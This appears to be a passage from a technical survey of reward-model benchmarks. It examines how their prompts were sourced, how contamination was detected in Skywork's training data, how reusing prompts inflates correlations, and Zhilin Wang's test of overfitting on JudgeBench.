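*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that records what each user had asked before and lists points that a good answer for that user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to cover these points and the rejected response to avoid them. Human annotators rated every response from 1 to 5 for how well it met the user's personal criteria. Depending on the subject, chosen responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93, and rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

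Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, scoring 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the subject. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored between 63.2% and 67.3%, compared with 90.2 on RewardBench. Reward models built for personalisation did no better. One, PAL, scored close to 50%, though the researchers had to adapt these methods because the dataset has only one question per user.

These results are weaker evidence about personalisation than they seem, because the main test gives the reward model no information about the user. The researchers left out the user's history because standard reward models haven't learned to use it and become less accurate with it. A model can therefore do well only by guessing what this person wants from the question alone, or by noticing differences in general quality. Such differences exist, since the rejected responses were rated 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness,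 even though the paper describes the two responses as equally good apart from the personal criteria.

RMGAP, by Zhou and Li, puts the preference into the prompt, so the reward model has the information it needs. For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. In one example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy explanation goes with one about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording it changes the ranking.

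This design cancels out any fixed preference for one style, because every response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always scored formal answers higher would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and would pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The best model got 69.97% of the pairs right and picked the best of the four 49.27% of the time. So the best reward models do respond to what a user asks for, but about half the time they still give the highest score to a response written for a different prompt.

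The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was less accurate on pairs from writing prompts (67.7%) and reasoning prompts (65.9%) than on those from chat and safety prompts (about 73% each). The labels came from a language model that decided which request each response suited. Other models reviewed the results, and people inspected a random 20%. A weakness of these labels is that no actual users confirmed they would have chosen the same response.

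*LegalRewardBench* tests professional standards with 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. Annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria based on a reference answer. Fixed rules or a language model then scored the answers, and a person checked each pair. The benchmark includes only pairs where the person agreed with the automatic score, which removes many of the disputed cases that make Arena votes hard to predict.

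Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.9%, and the best reward model that gives numerical scores, again Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 78.1%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which scores 93.1 on RewardBench, reached 67.0%. In a blind check of about 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 83.9% of the time, excluding ties. Claude's higher figure doesn't mean it understands the law better than they do, because by the earlier calculation 83.9% agreement would allow a limit of up to about 91%, and the check covered fewer than 70 pairs.

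Much of what this benchmark measures as preference is correctness. When the judges could also see the reference answer, Claude's accuracy rose to 91.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B's rose from 77.8% to 86.1%. Reference answers helped least with legal writing, where two of the five models tested did worse with them. Experts can set firm standards for which statute applies, but there is more than one good way to draft a pleading.

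### What an average score hides

Suppose 70% of users always want a detailed answer and 30% always want a brief one. A reward model that always favours detail agrees with 70% of the votes but is wrong every time for the users who want brief answers. Another reward model could also reach 70% by making mistakes equally often for both groups. Both would get the same benchmark score, but a chatbot trained with the first would consistently give the smaller group more detail than they want.

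An average also depends on the mix of requests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B agreed with 70.8% of the Arena votes on mathematics in *DualEval* but only 57.3% of those on coding, so a test with more mathematics would give it a higher average. Separate scores by subject and by length can reveal these differences.

Separate scores can't show whether a vote that the reward model failed to match was a mistake or a minority view. To distinguish the two, a benchmark needs several votes on each pair, as MultiPref has. The benchmark's makers could then estimate the limit on agreement and report accuracy separately for the pairs on which people agree. For pairs on which people disagree, they could check whether a reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

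## Where the benchmarks' prompts come from

A reward model's average score depends on the mix of prompts in the benchmark. Most benchmark makers took their prompts from existing tests of finished language models, such as AlpacaEval for chat and MATH for mathematics. Only a few benchmarks use prompts from real users.

### RewardBench's 2,985 prompts

Lambert and colleagues drew the four main sections of RewardBench from eight sources:

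| Source | Prompts | Subsets | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack | 984 | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust (164 each) | Testing models on code |
| MATH, through PRM800K | 447 | One subset | Testing models on competition mathematics |
| LLMBar | 419 | Natural (100), Neighbor (134), GPTInst (92), GPTOut (47), Manual (46) | Testing LLM judges |
| XSTest | 404 | Should refuse (154), should respond (250) | Testing when models refuse |
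| AlpacaEval | 290 | Easy (100), length (95), hard (95) | Testing models on chat |
| AI2 refusals | 200 | Dangerous (100), offensive (100) | Unfinished dataset on refusals |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | One subset | Testing when models refuse |
| MT-Bench | 105 | Easy (28), medium (40), hard (37) | Testing models on conversation |

Six of RewardBench's eight sources are downstream evaluations, which supplied 2,366 prompts, or 79% of the total. In AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a language model judges the answers. HumanEvalPack and MATH have answers that a program can check. RewardBench took the MATH problems from PRM800K, a dataset of language model solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. XSTest combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

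The other two sources are LLMBar, a test of LLM judges, and a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where most of the RewardBench team worked. LLMBar supplied 419 of the 456 items in the Chat Hard section, and many of its rejected responses look good but answer a slightly different prompt. The AI2 dataset supplied the 200 refusal prompts, about 7% of RewardBench's prompts. It was still in development, so those prompts were probably new to other developers when the benchmark appeared.

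RewardBench also has fewer different tasks than prompts. Its 984 code prompts come from HumanEvalPack, which contains the same 164 programming problems in six languages, so the benchmark has at most 2,165 different tasks. A reward model that misjudges a problem in Java may well misjudge it in C++ too, so the code prompts are less informative than 984 separate problems would be.

Lambert and colleagues often reused responses along with the prompts. For example, they paired answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B with answers from Guanaco 13B for AlpacaEval's "length" subset. Their code items pair a correct solution from HumanEvalPack with a buggy version.

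### Benchmarks built on the same pool

Three later benchmarks take their prompts from RewardBench or from its sources. Each benchmark's team changed one feature, such as style, wording or language, to measure how much it affects reward models.

For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used most of RewardBench's sources, though not all the same prompts, and had language models write new responses in varied styles. They started with 984 code prompts and 447 mathematics prompts, the same numbers as in RewardBench, so these are probably the same prompts. They also used AI2's refusal prompts. For chat, they started with all 805 AlpacaEval prompts and removed 286 that didn't concern facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?"

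Some of RM-Bench's published counts don't match. The paper gives the final number of chat items as 183 in the text and 129 in a table, and only 129 is consistent with the benchmark's total of 1,327. It also lists 529 mathematics items, although the team started with 447 prompts. Either the team made more than one item from some prompts or it used more prompts than the paper mentions.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reuses RewardBench's items but alters their text in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors that hit a neighbouring key. A language model also paraphrased the items, changing "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea".

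Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages for *M-RewardBench*. People then checked the translations, and the team removed prompts with several errors or with ideas specific to English, leaving 2,869 of the 2,985 items. They removed 62 of the 358 Chat items but only one of the 1,431 Reasoning items, probably because code and equations hardly need translation.

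M-RewardBench has 66,787 items, but 65,987 of them are the same 2,869 RewardBench items in 23 languages. The remaining 800 test whether a reward model can recognise the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese. They come from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators rated translations. The translated texts came from the 2020 and 2021 editions of WMT, an annual competition that used them to test machine translation systems.

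Benchmarks that reuse whole items also inherit their flaws. Wu and colleagues noticed that in all of RewardBench's mathematics items, the chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected response puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore pick the right response without checking the mathematics. RM-Bench avoids this flaw because GPT-4o wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions.

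### PPE's correctness set

Frick and colleagues built PPE's correctness set from five tests of language models: MATH, IFEval, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science) and MBPP-Plus (programming in Python). They drew 500 prompts at random from each test, or used all of them if the test had fewer. Four language models, one each from Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, then wrote 32 responses apiece to every prompt, and the test's own checker marked each response right or wrong. Each set of 32 responses comes from a single model, so a reward model can't find the correct ones by recognising the style of a stronger model.

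A prompt is useless for this test if all 32 responses are right or all are wrong, because the reward model then has no better response to find. Frick and colleagues removed these prompts and, with a few exceptions, those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, so most remaining prompts have 4 to 28 correct responses out of 32. They then drew about 128 of the remaining prompts for each model and test. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

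The number of different problems is even smaller, because each of the four models received its own random draw, so the same problem can appear up to four times with different responses. MBPP-Plus has fewer than 400 problems but supplied more than 500 of the 2,555 prompts, so some must appear more than once.

One purpose of the 10% limit was to remove questions that a model answered correctly by luck, with nonsensical reasoning. It probably removes only some of them. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. On a question with ten, a model that guesses at random on each of 32 attempts gets 3.2 right on average, and about 40% of the time it gets at least four right, enough to keep the question in the set. GPQA questions have four options, and a guessing model would get at least four right on about 97% of them.

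When lucky guesses remain, a reward model has to prefer responses that end with the right letter to score well, even though they may reason no better than the others. This may be one reason GPQA was hard for every reward model and LLM judge that Frick and colleagues tested. The highest accuracy was 0.63 on GPQA, compared with 0.81 on MMLU-Pro. GPQA's questions are also very difficult, which could explain much of the gap on its own.

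### JudgeBench and the frozen "live" tests

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for LLM judges that researchers now also use for reward models. The team had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

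The 350 pairs come from three existing tests. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, supplied 154 pairs. LiveBench supplied 98 on reasoning and 56 on mathematics, and LiveCodeBench supplied 42 on programming. Many of these questions are older than the tests they came from. LiveBench's reasoning problems come partly from an earlier test called BIG-Bench Hard, and its mathematics problems come from competitions such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench's problems come from programming contest sites.

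A second version of JudgeBench has 270 pairs with responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), it again has 154 pairs from MMLU-Pro, but only 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on programming. The MMLU-Pro exam questions make up 44% of the first version and 57% of the second, which may partly explain any difference between a reward model's averages on the two.

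LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions so that language models can't have seen all of them in training. JudgeBench loses this protection over time because its pairs are a fixed selection from 2024. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) has the same limitation. Its prompts come from a version of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Some were very recent when the benchmark appeared in July 2025, but developers could have trained newer models on all of them.

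### Real users' prompts in RMB

Zhou and colleagues took most of RMB's prompts from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. They wanted requests that people actually make, and they expected preferences to depend on the situation. For instance, a short answer suits someone who asks for a summary, but not necessarily someone who asks for a story.

The benchmark uses only English prompts, filtered by length and sorted into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Another filter adjusted the prompts' difficulty. The paper gives a total of 3,197 prompts, but elsewhere lists 2,134 for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness, which add up to 3,155. Each helpfulness prompt appears in about five pairs on average, and each harmlessness prompt in about seven.

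These prompts come from the part of WildChat that its creators had already released, so other developers could train on them. Their training data could include a prompt and ChatGPT's reply, but not the answers that RMB compares or GPT-4's ratings of them. The correct answers to MATH and MMLU-Pro questions are public, so training data could include those as well.

### Why benchmark makers reuse prompts

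The strongest reason for reusing existing questions is that their answers are already known. Tan and colleagues argue that paid annotators can't reliably check difficult mathematics or code in the time they have, and may choose a longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. A test with an answer key avoids this problem, and its questions have usually already had some checking.

Ready-made checkers also make very large experiments practical. Frick and colleagues could automatically mark up to 320,000 responses before selecting the final 81,760. But Tan and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro's checker sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, so they also checked the answers with GPT-4o-mini and removed responses where the two results differed.

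For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues could check mathematics and code responses automatically, using answer keys and unit tests. They had neither for chat, so people had to check that each chosen response was correct and that each rejected response contained an error. Only 129 of the 519 chat prompts were kept, if the paper's table of statistics is right.

Reusing prompts also allows controlled comparisons. Gureja and colleagues found that the reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 20.8 points lower on the Chat section in the 23 translations than in English, while GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored only 1.6 points lower. If each language had its own prompts, harder questions could have caused the drop. Translation errors may still explain some of the drop, since the team found that reward models did better on better translations.

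Results on familiar tests are also easier to interpret, because developers already know roughly how hard the tests are. Frick and colleagues chose their tests partly because they were widely used and reputable, but their method works with any test that has an automatic checker.

These reasons for reusing prompts are convincing for mathematics, code and exam questions, but weaker for open-ended chat, because AlpacaEval has no answer key and people have to judge the responses anyway. Reuse then saves only the effort of finding prompts, which is small for a team that runs a popular chatbot site. PPE's preference set shows that such a team can collect many new prompts.

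### Checking RewardBench 2's comparison table

The paper on RewardBench 2 includes a table that compares it with earlier benchmarks. Among other things, Malik and colleagues mark whether each benchmark has "human prompts" and "unseen prompts". The original papers support most of these entries, but they also give a more detailed picture:

| Benchmark | Prompt source | Written by | Published before? |
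|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Eight sources, mainly downstream evaluations | Mostly test makers and contest authors | Yes, except probably 200 refusal prompts |
| RM-Bench | Largely the same sources | Mostly test makers and contest authors | Yes |
| reWordBench | RewardBench | The same authors, with changes by software | Yes, in the original wording |
| M-RewardBench | RewardBench and MAPLE | The same authors, with machine translation | Yes, mostly in English |
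| PPE, correctness set | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus, IFEval | Exam and contest authors, experts, researchers | Yes |
| PPE, preference set | Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | Marked as unseen in the RewardBench 2 paper |
| JudgeBench | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | Exam, puzzle and contest authors | Yes |
| RMB | Mainly released WildChat data | ChatGPT users | Yes, as chat logs |
| RewardBench 2 | Unreleased WildChat data, CoCoNot, the team itself | About 70% by chatbot users | Mostly no |

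The "human prompts" column is easy to misread because Malik and colleagues use "human" to mean prompts from real chatbot conversations, and they give this definition with a different table. RewardBench gets a cross in the column, although people wrote its competition problems and many of its other prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe RewardBench's prompts as a mixture of synthetic and real in their own comparison.

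RewardBench 2's table gives the benchmark a tick for unseen prompts, which is too generous if it means all of them are unseen. By the paper's domain counts, 1,313 of the 1,865 prompts come from unreleased user conversations. The team wrote another 102 with some help from AI models, so these are new but not "human" in the table's sense. The other 450, which test safety, are based on CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when a model should refuse. Elsewhere, the paper accurately describes the benchmark as having "majority unseen prompts".

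The cross marking PPE's preference set as not covering several skills is also debatable, because Frick and colleagues score seven groups of prompts separately. The cross makes sense only if a "skill" must be a separate task with its own kind of label.

Malik and colleagues also write that RM-Bench, reWordBench and M-RewardBench use RewardBench's prompt pool. All three do, but RM-Bench also used AlpacaEval prompts that RewardBench had not selected, and M-RewardBench added 800 translation items. These additions don't affect the table, because they had also been published.

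The table's main distinction, between reused and new prompts, matters most when researchers check whether a benchmark predicts how well a reward model performs in use. Malik and colleagues checked this using best-of-N sampling on seven downstream evaluations. Three of them (MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and HumanEval+) draw on the same tests as RewardBench, and two (MATH and IFEval) are sources of PPE's correctness set. They compared RewardBench 2's prompts with those of twenty common downstream evaluations and found no overlap.

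## How reused prompts distort the results

Reusing prompts can distort benchmark results in three ways. Test prompts may get into a reward model's training data (contamination). Developers may choose a reward model using the same prompts they later use to evaluate the policy model, so the two results agree partly because the prompts are the same. Developers may adjust a model until it does well on a fixed public test, even if they never train on the test's prompts. Contamination is the easiest to document, but in the best-known case it seems to have had little effect on scores.

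### Test prompts in Skywork's training data

In September 2024 Skywork AI released two reward models and a training dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. By October the models held first and seventh place on RewardBench's leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes how the team assembled the data from public sources. About 73% of the pairs came from Magpie, a method that has a language model invent the prompts.

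A chatbot normally receives a user's message inside formatting that marks where the message begins. Magpie supplies the formatting but no message, and the model writes a request that a user might make. The model then answers its own request several times, and an older reward model, ArmoRM, picks the best and worst answers. One Magpie dataset, Magpie Ultra, came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and supplied 27,785 of Skywork's pairs.

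Prompts produced this way can overlap with a test's prompts even though nobody copies them. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, which Lambert posted on GitHub as natolambert, reported that 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, or 23%, overlapped with Skywork's training prompts. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them when it generated requests.

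This could happen even if Meta had not trained on a test. Some prompts in LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, originally came from Alpaca, a popular training dataset. Lambert writes that the origin of each prompt still needs investigation.

### How the overlap check works

Lambert's script looks for n-gram overlap, meaning runs of n consecutive words that appear in two texts. It compares every run of 7 to 13 words in the first user message of each training pair with those in each RewardBench prompt. The score for two prompts is the number of runs they share, with extra points if a run occurs more than once. Any score above zero counts as a match, so one shared run of seven words is enough. Longer runs raise the score but never create a new match, because two texts that share a longer run also share a run of seven words.

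If two prompts share a single unbroken passage of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 13 and no repeated runs, the score is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7(L-9).$$

Lambert's three strongest examples score 2,128, 350 and 294, for shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. The prompts are requests for the chatbot to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, to act as a novelist, and to generate keywords for TikTok advertisements. Passages this long are almost certainly copies. A pair that shares only seven words scores 1 but counts just as much towards the total of 673.

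| Source in RewardBench | Prompts | Matches | Share | Matches by subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 447 | 233 | 52% | One subset |
| HumanEvalPack | 984 | 297 | 30% | Rust 53; Go, Java, JavaScript and Python 50 each; C++ 44 |
| AI2 refusals | 200 | 63 | 32% | Dangerous 32, offensive 31 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 36 | 9% | GPTInst 12, Neighbor 12, Manual 5, Natural 5, GPTOut 2 |
| AlpacaEval | 290 | 32 | 11% | Easy 11, length 11, hard 10 |
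| MT-Bench | 105 | 10 | 10% | Medium 5, hard 5 |
| XSTest | 404 | 2 | 0.5% | Should refuse 2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | 0 | 0% | None |

The total probably overstates the number of different tasks. About 50 HumanEvalPack prompts matched in each of its six languages, and these are probably much the same problems. Counting each problem once would reduce the total to roughly 430. The script also checks each of Skywork's sources separately and adds up the results, so a RewardBench prompt that matches two sources counts twice.

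### Copies or stock phrases

Many matches could come from stock phrasing. "What is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18?" and the same question about 84 and 120 share seven words, so the script would match them even though they are different problems. The script also uses its software's default settings, which ignore punctuation and one-character words, so it removes single digits and variables such as $x$ before the comparison. Mathematics has many set phrases, which may be one reason it has the highest share of matches.

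The number of matching training prompts also suggests that stock phrases caused many of the matches. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran Lambert's script and found 5,402 matching training prompts, about eight for every matching RewardBench prompt. They then removed all the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining data as version 0.2. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, to 445, but the number of matching RewardBench prompts by less than a third, to 460.

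Magpie Ultra therefore had, on average, at least seven matching prompts for each test prompt it matched. That seems like a lot if the model was reciting prompts from memory, though a language model can write many variations on a problem it has memorised. Memorisation by Llama 3.1 405B can't explain the other 460 matches, because they come from Skywork's other sources. One possible source for AI2's refusal prompts is WildGuardMix, a safety dataset also from AI2.

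In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked a later and much larger dataset for shared runs of 13 words, and about 23% of the samples they flagged were not contamination. At that rate, about 155 of the 673 matches would be false alarms. This is only a rough guide, because the datasets differ and a seven-word threshold should produce more false alarms than a 13-word one. Lambert published the overlapping prompts, so anyone can read them and count the real copies.

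### Scores before and after cleaning

If contamination had raised the Skywork models' scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues retrained both models on version 0.2, and their overall scores rose slightly:

| Model and data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
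| Gemma 2 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The paper describes this as an improvement in every category except Chat, which is true only of the smaller model. The larger model improved in Chat and got worse in Chat Hard. Both models improved in Reasoning, which contains the mathematics and code prompts, where most of the matches were.

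These gains are too small to show that cleaning helped. A score near 94 on 2,985 prompts has a margin of error of almost one point, and the team also started using a validation set to decide when to stop training. When they removed the remaining matches, the scores stayed almost the same.

Contamination of this kind may have little effect because only the prompts leaked. For a leaked coding problem, the training data contained two answers by Llama and a preference label from ArmoRM. RewardBench uses a different pair, a correct solution and a buggy version of it. A reward model could become familiar with the problem during training, but it could not memorise which of RewardBench's responses was chosen, as it could if the responses and labels had leaked too.

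Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. Results in their 2025 paper fit this explanation. A reward model trained only on Magpie Ultra, the source with the worst reputation for contamination, scored 68.1 on RewardBench, while models trained on three other Magpie datasets scored between 87.4 and 87.8.

Other training datasets also overlapped with RewardBench. Preference 700K, a larger public dataset, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, and Nectar matched 381. When the Skywork team trained the same two base models on Preference 700K, the models scored 86.9 and 88.1, well below the versions trained on Skywork's own data. Preference 700K matched more of the test and still gave lower scores, so the overlap can't be the main reason for Skywork's lead.

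The two versions of the Skywork models also score differently on other benchmarks, but neither version is consistently better. On RM-Bench, which shares many prompts with RewardBench, the smaller model's score fell from 71.8 to 64.7 after cleaning, while the larger one's fell by less than a point. Both improved by about two points on PPE's correctness set, which includes MATH problems. Both scored slightly lower on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were new, so leaked prompts should have made no difference.

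### Choosing and grading on the same prompts

A benchmark can mislead developers even if no reward model has seen its prompts. Suppose three reward models are equally good at mathematics, and each prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one on 60% of all problems. A benchmark tests them on ten problems, and by luck model A gets eight right, B six and C four.

A researcher now wants to know whether the benchmark predicts how useful the reward models are. A policy model writes one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten problems, and each reward model picks the solution to submit. The result depends on which ten problems the researcher uses:

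| Reward model | Benchmark | Policy test, same ten problems | Policy test, ten new problems (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the policy test reuses the benchmark's problems, the benchmark predicts its results perfectly, and a researcher would report a correlation of 1 even though the benchmark had measured only luck. The benchmark predicts nothing about results on new problems, where a developer who chose A for its eight correct answers should expect six.

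The example assumes that a reward model that misjudges a problem does so whatever the solutions look like. Real reward models are less consistent, because a policy model writes different solutions from those in the benchmark. They also differ in ability, so some of the correlation is genuine. If $V_a$ is the variation in scores due to real ability, $V_p$ the variation due to luck with particular prompts, and $V_o$ all other luck, and these are the same for both tests, then

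$$\text{correlation}_{\text{same}} = \frac{V_a + V_p}{V_a + V_p + V_o}, \qquad \text{correlation}_{\text{new}} = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_p + V_o}.$$

With values of 4, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.8 on the same prompts but only 0.4 on new ones, so half of the apparent agreement comes from reusing prompts. This effect is smaller in larger tests, which reduce luck with prompts, and when reward models differ widely in ability.

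This problem affects validating RewardBench with MATH or AlpacaEval, and PPE's correctness set with MATH or IFEval. A high correlation with MATH scores would still be useful to a developer who only wants to raise a policy model's MATH score, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that are good at mathematics in general.

### Tuning to a fixed test

Developers who repeatedly test new versions of a model on one benchmark can fit the model to that benchmark without training on any of its items. They keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes raise it only by luck.

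The 2024 Skywork paper compares eight training losses by their RewardBench scores. The standard Bradley-Terry loss came first with 93.8, ahead of two variants with 93.7 and 93.6. These differences are too small to show which loss is better, but a developer who has to choose one will often pick the one with the highest score.

The choice of data probably matters more. After releasing their models, the team filtered the training data further, which raised the larger model's RewardBench score from 93.8 to 96.3. Adding 20,000 selected pairs then raised it to 96.8. The team did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected better reward models or overfitting to RewardBench.

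Choosing the best-scoring of several model versions inflates the reported score, even without deliberate tuning. A RewardBench score near 94 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If a developer tests eight equally good models and their chance errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.6 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but developers often test far more than eight.

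The effects of tuning to a benchmark can also spread from one developer to another. According to the 2025 Skywork paper, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. If the shared data happens to suit RewardBench, all of these models benefit, including those whose developers didn't tune for it themselves.

### Zhilin Wang's test on JudgeBench

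In July 2025, Skywork released Skywork-Reward-V2, its second series of reward models. The most accurate, an experimental model with "40M" in its name, scored 97.8 on RewardBench and 96.0 on RM-Bench. It outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), who had helped create the HelpSteer2 dataset, argued that Skywork's large gains on every benchmark at once were implausible. He also objected that Skywork had not released the training data and that its paper did not test whether the reward models improved a policy model. He was especially surprised by the JudgeBench result, where a model with eight billion parameters that gives its score in one step roughly matched o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

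Wang didn't have the training data, so he looked for signs of overfitting in the model's behaviour on JudgeBench's 154 MMLU-Pro pairs. The prompts in these pairs end with an instruction to write the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which makes the answer easier for a program to find. MMLU-Pro's own prompts don't contain this instruction. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters in the responses, but left the reasoning and the single answer letter. This didn't change which response was correct, so he expected a reward model that judged the answers themselves to score about the same.

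| Skywork reward model | Original | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model lost 21 of the 154 items, while the others lost seven to nine each. It had been well ahead of the other V2 model based on Llama, but fell slightly behind it without the instruction. Wang concludes that the 40M model overfitted to this part of JudgeBench much more than the others did, and may have gained from contamination or from data chosen to suit the benchmark.

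A model's score can drop even if the model was not trained on the test. Skywork released the v0.1 data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, yet the model trained on it lost 5.5 points. The repeated letters may make the final answer easier for any reward model to detect. The change therefore seems to lower scores by about five points normally, which leaves eight or nine points of the 40M model's drop to explain.

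Chance could explain some of that. Wang doesn't report how many items changed in each direction. If, for example, 28 went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, the 13.6-point drop would have a margin of error of about seven points. The 40M model almost certainly relied on the instruction somewhat, but it is less certain that it relied on the instruction more than the other models did.

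The test also can't show how the model came to rely on the instruction. Training on JudgeBench's own items would cause this, but so might training on data from another source in the same format. The result doesn't discredit the whole V2 series, because with the instruction removed, the 40M model still scored 13.9 points higher than the v0.1 model, and the ordinary V2 model scored 17.1 points higher.

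Wang also suspected the base model, since Meta may have trained Llama on test prompts. He said that Llama 3.1 8B beat the newer Qwen3 8B by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after both were trained on the same preference data. But those gaps match the scores of the 40M model, which had extra data. The two models that did share their data differ by 10.2 and 6.6 points, based on the scores in the Skywork paper. These gaps are still large, but the Llama model lost less than the Qwen model when Wang removed the instruction, so his test provides no evidence that Llama was the cause.

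### Skywork's account of its data

In a later version of the V2 paper, Liu, Zeng and colleagues respond to several of these concerns, but they don't discuss Wang's test. They write that all 40 million preference pairs came from public datasets, mostly on Hugging Face. More than 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. The team kept 26 million pairs after checks by people, language models and reward models. For the 40M model, they also used discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

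They used Lambert's script to remove any pair that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark prompt. They then searched the responses as well as the prompts for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and used a language model to judge whether each new match was real. This stricter check found no further contamination.

The sentence with JudgeBench's five-letter instruction is 15 words long, so the 13-word filter should have flagged every training prompt that contained it word for word. If the filter worked as described, copied prompts probably don't explain Wang's result. However, the team treated common phrases as false alarms, so they might reasonably have kept a different question that ended with the same instruction. A model could learn to use the repeated letters from such prompts without being trained on any JudgeBench questions.

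The later version also includes the policy training that Wang had found missing. The team trained two language models with different reward models and averaged the results on four chat tests:

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
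| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The V2 models produced better policy models than older reward models did, including one with 27 billion parameters. Skywork's researchers also compared their reward models with human choices on a private test set. The Llama-based V2 model matched those choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the V2 series improved on Skywork's earlier models in ways that matter for training. But the team ran these experiments on the ordinary V2 models, not the 40M model, which had the largest drop, so the results don't settle the dispute about that model. The private test set also came from Skywork, so it may favour models that learned from data labelled by the same annotators.

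### What contamination checks miss

An n-gram check with a higher word threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more copies. At seven words, different problems match because they share a phrase, while at 13, someone could hide a copied prompt by changing one word in every 13. Wang points out that a language model can easily paraphrase a question, and that a multiple-choice question may escape detection if its options are reordered or labeled "a." instead of "A)".

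The method misses translated prompts, because a German version of an English prompt shares almost no word sequences with it. M-RewardBench consists mostly of translations like this, and anyone who collects public data could include them by accident. Skywork reports that over 95% of its 40 million pairs are in English. That leaves up to two million in other languages, and checking those against English prompts would reveal little.

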